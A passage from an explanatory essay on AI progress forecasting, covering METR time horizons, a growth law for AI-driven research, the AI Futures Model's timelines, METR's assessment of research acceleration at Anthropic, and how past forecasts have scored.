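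METR agrees with much of this. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer cannot score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

The rate of progress may carry over to other kinds of work better than the level of capability does. Newman expected AI to improve at different speeds in different fields, just as wind turbines have fallen in price more slowly than solar panels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, although much of the data was less reliable than in the original study.

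In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that 50% success is too low a bar because the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. The 80% horizons in the table are four to ten times shorter than the 50% ones, so this is a strong objection to treating a 16-hour horizon as two days of dependable work, but a weaker objection to the trend, because METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

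METR has since tried to measure less tidy work. In July 2026 it proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Below that budget, the agent is better value. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed in this contest. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

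On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

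As another check, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses records of real work inside the company to estimate how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

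In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Similar data from Google gives about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's tests and the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times outsiders, while a specialist who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a three- or fourfold gap.

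Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The company's own figures show faster growth at lower success rates. Agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks in October than on two- to four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Changes in which tasks researchers delegated could explain some of this growth. If both findings are right, agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

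A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would delay a forecast by a fixed amount. At the four-month doubling rate, it takes about 20 months to make up a 33-fold difference. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, no fixed delay will correct the forecast, and the date when a model completes month-long benchmark tasks will be a poor guide to when AI can do a month of someone's job.

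## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

Trends in compute and time horizons reflect the work of human researchers, who until recently had only modest help from AI. If AI takes over much of that work, those trends may no longer predict progress well. Better AI could build still better AI, speeding up progress. The strong version of this loop, in which AI systems develop better successors with little or no human work, is called recursive self-improvement. But each improvement could also be so much harder to find than the last that the extra help makes little difference.

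### A growth law for AI software

Economists have a simple law for the pace of research, which forecasters apply to AI. Let A be software efficiency, the same quantity as algorithmic efficiency in compute-based forecasts, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures the return on extra effort, and is usually below 1 because teams working in parallel duplicate some work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 24% unless effort grows.

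Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1 and slows if it is less than 1. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first takes 12 months and λ is 0.6.

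| β | λ/β | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 10.4 months | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 14.8 months | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

The doublings in the top row get steadily shorter, and if the law held, efficiency would become infinite in under eight years. The law must break down before then, but it could hold long enough to matter a great deal.

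A forecaster can estimate λ/β from past growth in efficiency and effort. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and λ/β equals the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of effort's. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency triples every year. If effort means staff, and staff numbers double every year (an invented rate), λ/β is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, and the loop accelerates. If effort means computing power for experiments, and it grows fivefold a year, as computing power for the largest training runs has, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.7, and the loop fades. Whether AI research can keep accelerating therefore depends heavily on whether staff or computing power limits it.

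### Scarce chips and staff productivity

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Suppose that research effort is R = L^0.5 × K^0.5, where L is the labour of people and AI together and K is the computing power available for experiments. If K is fixed, quadrupling the labour only doubles the effort, and the loop accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 2. The loop would then slow down even in the top row of the table. If every idea needed its own large training run, extra researchers would add nothing once all the chips were busy. But better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and good researchers learn more from small experiments, so the same chips can support more research.

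By the same reasoning, doubling staff productivity does not double the pace of progress. Uplift is how many times more productive people are with AI than without it. An acceleration factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. With the numbers above, an uplift of 2 multiplies research effort by 1.41 and the pace of software progress by 1.41^0.6, or 1.23. The overall speedup is smaller because software is only part of progress. If physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency had been growing threefold, effective compute grows only 9% faster than before.

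| Uplift for all research staff | Pace of software progress | Overall acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 1.21 |
| 12 | 2.11 | 1.45 |
| 28 | 2.72 | 1.70 |

The exponents are made up, and a company with plenty of chips would get more acceleration from each unit of uplift. But under any plausible exponents, an acceleration factor of 2 is a much larger claim than an uplift of 2.

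### "AI 2027" and the AI Futures Model

The scenario "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, brought this feedback loop to a wide audience. In it, a fictional American company automates its programming, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. In August 2026 the forecasters judged that real progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

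Their AI Futures Model quantifies this scenario. It first estimates how much effective compute developers need to build an Automated Coder, an AI worth more to them for coding than their human software engineers. It then simulates how automated coding speeds up research and how AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added to the model the time needed to train a new AI before better software brings any benefit, which lowered the model's probability of very fast progress.

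The original model used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues now consider this a weak basis, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the trend should curve upwards, and the curvature assumed can change the forecast date for an Automated Coder enormously.

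Their preferred anchor is coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

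| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The largest uncertainty is how much AI already helps programmers. The two estimates of this lead to forecast dates for the Automated Coder that are two and a half years apart.

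The doubling time also comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later answers, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, partly deferring to researchers he respects. The surveys would distort the growth rate if staff grew more enthusiastic with each new model, rather than always exaggerating by the same proportion.

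Revenue is the third anchor, since customers pay more as AI does more useful work. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if each company had kept growing at the same rate.

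The three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find "somewhat encouraging". The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs. Lifland and colleagues' overall forecasts in August, which assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, were much further apart than the anchors' dates.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
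|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Trials, surveys and lines of code

The best experiment on whether AI speeds up software developers used tools that are now old. In METR's 2025 trial (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

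The trial shows little about the agents of late 2026, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. It is more useful as evidence about self-reports. A job that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers would have guessed 80, so they overstated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a reported uplift of 4x to 2.7x, which is still large. But there is no reason to think the error stays the same as tools and workers change.

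In a later study, METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR believes these figures are too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. As AI improves, this kind of trial becomes harder to run, and the developers who still take part become less typical.

Surveys avoid that problem but have others. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. Respondents may also mean different things by the same number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, in the strict sense, a fourfold uplift would leave Anthropic indifferent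 between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without AI. It calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, argues that the increase still implies an uplift of more than 2x for researchers. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple version of the argument, coding has a weight of one third in research output (an invented figure) and everything else is unchanged. Eight times the code then multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2.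 If half of the new code is padding, the multiplier drops to 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these measures concern the inputs to research. METR tried to measure whether AI progress itself had sped up at one frontier developer, Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

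The team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, helped raise the estimate. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

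The confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated how good its models were, which would make later growth look too fast. Another explanation METR gives is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

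After considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that members of the team disagreed about the estimate. METR had expected no marked acceleration, because research gets harder and progress depends on growing compute.

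It is much less certain that AI caused the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but better ideas, more staff and one-off gains from new training methods could have contributed. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. There is a precedent for such causes, since Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, when AI was doing little research on its own. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

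In informal Slack polls cited in the assessment, staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

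METR saw no sign that shortages of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. This uncertainty matters because, under the growth law, a shortage of computing power for experiments could determine whether the loop accelerates or fades.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes METR to imply that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to fit it together.

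METR says its estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, if causes other than AI matter more than METR thinks, or if the index overstates models' abilities because it tests work that is easy to check. The estimate could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently or if further automation has begun to compound. Index scores have also sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

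Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied the same day and agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though he found the effect hard to quantify. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

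Anthropic's earlier statements are a reason to want that analysis in detail. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy.

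### The AI Futures update of 10 November

Five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now speeds up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The estimate is based on METR's overall factor of about 2 and its guess that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. The result is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 if the causes add, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 if they multiply. The same calculations with the measured factor of 1.9 give 1.72 and 1.67, so 1.7 is a fair summary of METR's central figures.

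The possible range is much wider. If AI is still responsible for 80% of the extra speed, an overall factor of 1.3 gives an AI-driven factor of 1.24, and an overall factor of 3 gives 2.6. If the overall factor is 2 but AI is responsible for half of the extra speed, the AI-driven factor is 1.5.

A factor of 1.7 would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Lifland and colleagues stress that reaching this factor takes far more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With the invented exponents in the table above, it would take about a 28-fold uplift, and the 12-fold uplift from the Slack polls would give a factor of only 1.45. Either computing power limits research less than those exponents imply, or AI's share of the acceleration is lower than METR's guess.

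Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The forecasters looked for what was wrong with the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. Meanwhile, they tried several simpler ways to estimate the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could outdo the best human researchers on its own.

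| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
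| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with an AI-driven factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out further speed-up from automation, so their estimates are conservative in that respect. Davidson's model applies only if λ/β is high enough for software progress to sustain the loop without more chips. The February 2027 date becomes later if the runs must also match an AI-driven factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most runs that reach 1.7.

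All the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the others had given it a lower chance. The forecasters wrote the update quickly and say it may contain modelling errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

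The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because several of them depend on Anthropic's staff surveys, its index or its records of automation. One bias at that company could move most of the dates together. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, estimates that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The same caution applies to this estimate, because it extends the same automation records as the third method in the table.

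The size of the revision is also open to question. If a model gives a claim a 4% chance, evidence that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should raise the probability to about 17%. Evidence 20 times as likely would raise it to 45%. METR's wide range and its rough guess about AI's share look closer to the first case than to proof. The forecasters can reasonably answer that the 4% came from a model they no longer trust, and that they had other evidence besides the unreleased models' scores. But keeping only the runs that match a factor of 1.7 assumes that the factor is roughly right.

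### Other readings of the evidence

Some readers thought METR's result only confirmed what they already believed. thezvi found it unsurprising and criticised forecasters who had expected less, such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

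The same index is consistent with a smaller acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the scores well. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors, and a developer gets the benefit of moving up a class only once, so on this reading part of the past year's progress will not recur. If AI caused 80% of the increase in slope, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5. That is still an acceleration, and METR's unreleased models count against a jump alone, but the forecasts for early 2027 would have much less support.

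Naam disputes the inference from AI's benchmark performance to its performance in research. He compares internal records from OpenAI and Google with the usual trends, including the path in "AI 2027", which he finds far too optimistic about the research tasks that AI can complete at work. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such records when they built their models, but he thinks the records should now replace the extrapolations.

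Naam's evidence and METR's can both be right, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and Naam's evidence concerns messier ones. The feedback loop depends on both kinds of task. An agent that writes training code twice as well each year will speed up research for a while, but people will limit the pace if they still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. Naam's findings are therefore stronger evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 than against the speed-up that METR measured.

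They are weaker evidence about Anthropic. Naam hardly uses Anthropic's data because the company has not released records as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic could have found a better way to use AI in research than its rivals, or its index could be rising faster than its agents' usefulness. Success rates on its researchers' real tasks, sorted by length and type like OpenAI's, would help distinguish these two explanations.

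## Why forecasters disagree and how their past forecasts have scored

Naam and the AI Futures Project drew very different conclusions from the same year of AI progress about how soon AI could take over research. Some such disagreements come from differing definitions, and others from judgements that published data cannot yet settle. Many short-range forecasts can now be checked, and most of them predicted slower progress than occurred.

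### The same question and the same data

The Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition of AGI also requires the system to be commercially available and to cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The cost limit pushes the forecast dates later, because a system that could do every desk job at ten times the cost of staff would not count.

People who answer the same question also give different dates. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the year ahead and to say when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as defined in the AI Impacts surveys. Half expected it by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The median answer from AI researchers in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey was 2042.

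Much of that gap probably comes from differences in who answered. The AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters of respondents gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. People who worry about AI are more likely to read such a newsletter, and they may also expect AGI sooner than most published researchers do.

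Debate does not reliably close such gaps. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, discussed the risks from AI for months and still disagreed substantially. They add that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. For example, the three forecasters at the AI Futures Project share a model, but in August their dates for a 90% chance of an Automated Coder ranged from 2030 to 2070.

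More measurements may not help if people disagree about what the measurements mean. Some people think automating AI research would transform the economy, while others who accept the same test results doubt the effects would be so large. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study of this problem with eight experts and ten superforecasters.

### Whether current methods are enough

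According to Sarma and colleagues, the central disagreement in AGI forecasting is arguably whether bigger training runs and gradual improvements will be enough to reach AGI. Optimists expect they will be, because scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude. Sceptics think today's models lack something essential, such as an understanding of cause and effect, which more computation will not supply.

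LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was hitting a wall. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

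Marcus's prediction of a wall has done badly as a forecast of test scores. The best scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be hard to solve by memorisation. Sarma and colleagues are unsure how much of this is better abstract reasoning and how much is skill at that type of puzzle.

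These scores are weaker evidence about AGI, because each side can fit them to its own view. An optimist can call reasoning models a gradual improvement, and a sceptic can call them one of the new ideas that AI needed. Nobody can score LeCun's or Karpathy's dates yet, because a decade has not passed since they gave them.

Some sceptics go further and argue that current systems could not invent the methods that would replace them. If so, automated research would speed up work on existing methods and then stall. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Large gains on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks would be evidence that current methods are adequate, while little improvement in those abilities despite rising scores on ordinary benchmarks would strengthen the sceptics' case.

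### How quickly capability becomes economic change

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Even with more capable models, companies have to reorganise their work, regulators have to approve new uses, and somebody has to accept liability for mistakes. Workers and voters may also resist.

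People who expect faster change reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They also argue that history may be a poor guide, because a sufficiently capable AI might learn on the job and help redesign the factory around itself, which an electric motor could not do. Defenders of the slower view answer that signing up for a chatbot is very different from rebuilding a company around one.

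Early evidence fits both views. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 completed more tasks at higher quality when the work suited the model, but did substantially worse when it did not. A study in Denmark found that AI had little effect on the labour market through early 2024. Both results predate capable agents, and electricity took decades to raise productivity.

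In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave another 35% chance that it would be bigger, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. As a group, they are therefore uncertain whether AI is a normal technology or an unprecedented one.

Slow adoption matters a great deal for forecasts of jobs and economic growth, but much less for the date when AGI first exists. A developer could automate its own research even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly, because the developer needs no regulator's approval to use its own model. Slow adoption would delay AGI mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for training.

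### From benchmarks to open-ended work

Forecasters can agree about future test scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. They differ mainly in how much they think can be learned about progress towards AGI from benchmark scores. Like METR's tasks, most tests of AI research are tidier than the real work.

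Redwood Research found that the models of early 2026 beat its expectations on very large software tasks whose results can be checked easily and with few resources. It separates these from tasks that also need new ideas, and success on the first kind is weaker evidence of ability on the second. An AI could write a huge program to a clear specification and still be poor at deciding which program was worth writing. 80,000 Hours lists AI's continued struggle to run a business alongside its breakthrough in mathematics, and the low success rates in OpenAI's internal records also suggest that AI's abilities are uneven.

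### Scores from the LEAP panel

Todd compared many forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. The table combines his figures with the panel's published medians.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most panellists | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
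| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most panellists 4% | 5.7% |

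The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Only 23% of the panel's experts expected models to saturate it by the end of 2030. Todd expected models to score 97% in 2030, and they came close to that four years early.

The result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, is less precise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level experts had predicted for the end of 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. The hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and chance alone could move such a score by ten points or more. A reader also pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. The experts'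 forecast was still too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the scores suggest.

METR's May time-horizon result had passed only the public's median forecast, but the other groups' forecasts were on course to be too low, with more than seven months left. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, so the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by December implied doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, yet the median expert expected this in 2030. The two medians may come from different people, but many experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown. Superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, and the public expected it in 2037.

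The revenue result depends partly on how the companies count annualised revenue. Todd's own forecast that the frontier companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Benchmark results tend to follow an S-curve, and near the bottom of the curve a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If the odds of a correct answer doubled every three months (a rate chosen only for illustration), a score of 2% would become 25% after one year and 84% after two.

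Superforecasters may also have underestimated how soon AI would match them. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with superforecasters'. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports when each group expected AI to beat the human baseline. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the questions settled so far are skewed towards short-range topics with plenty of data.

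### Two other scored sets of forecasts

The AI Digest's respondents, who expected AGI much sooner than most people, forecast benchmark results well. These are their median forecasts for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Question | Value when asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
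| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The most striking error was in the revenue forecast. The starting figure was several months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, the growth rates people were using would have led to a forecast of about $19 billion. The respondents also overestimated public concern about technology. They predicted test results better than real-world outcomes, for which they had less data to extrapolate from.

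The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covers a longer period, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, but they overestimated progress in climate technology, so their error on AI did not come from a general tendency to underestimate technical progress.

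### The mathematics forecasts

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open mathematics problem until about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize each. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October it claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians have not formally validated the Navier–Stokes proof, and Todd says doing so could take several years. Until they do, nobody can score the 2054 forecast as 28 years too late. If the proof fails but many of the other results hold up, the forecast will still look much too late.

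Few people predicted this. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". That year, a quarter of the experts in LEAP gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

### Forecasts that came too early

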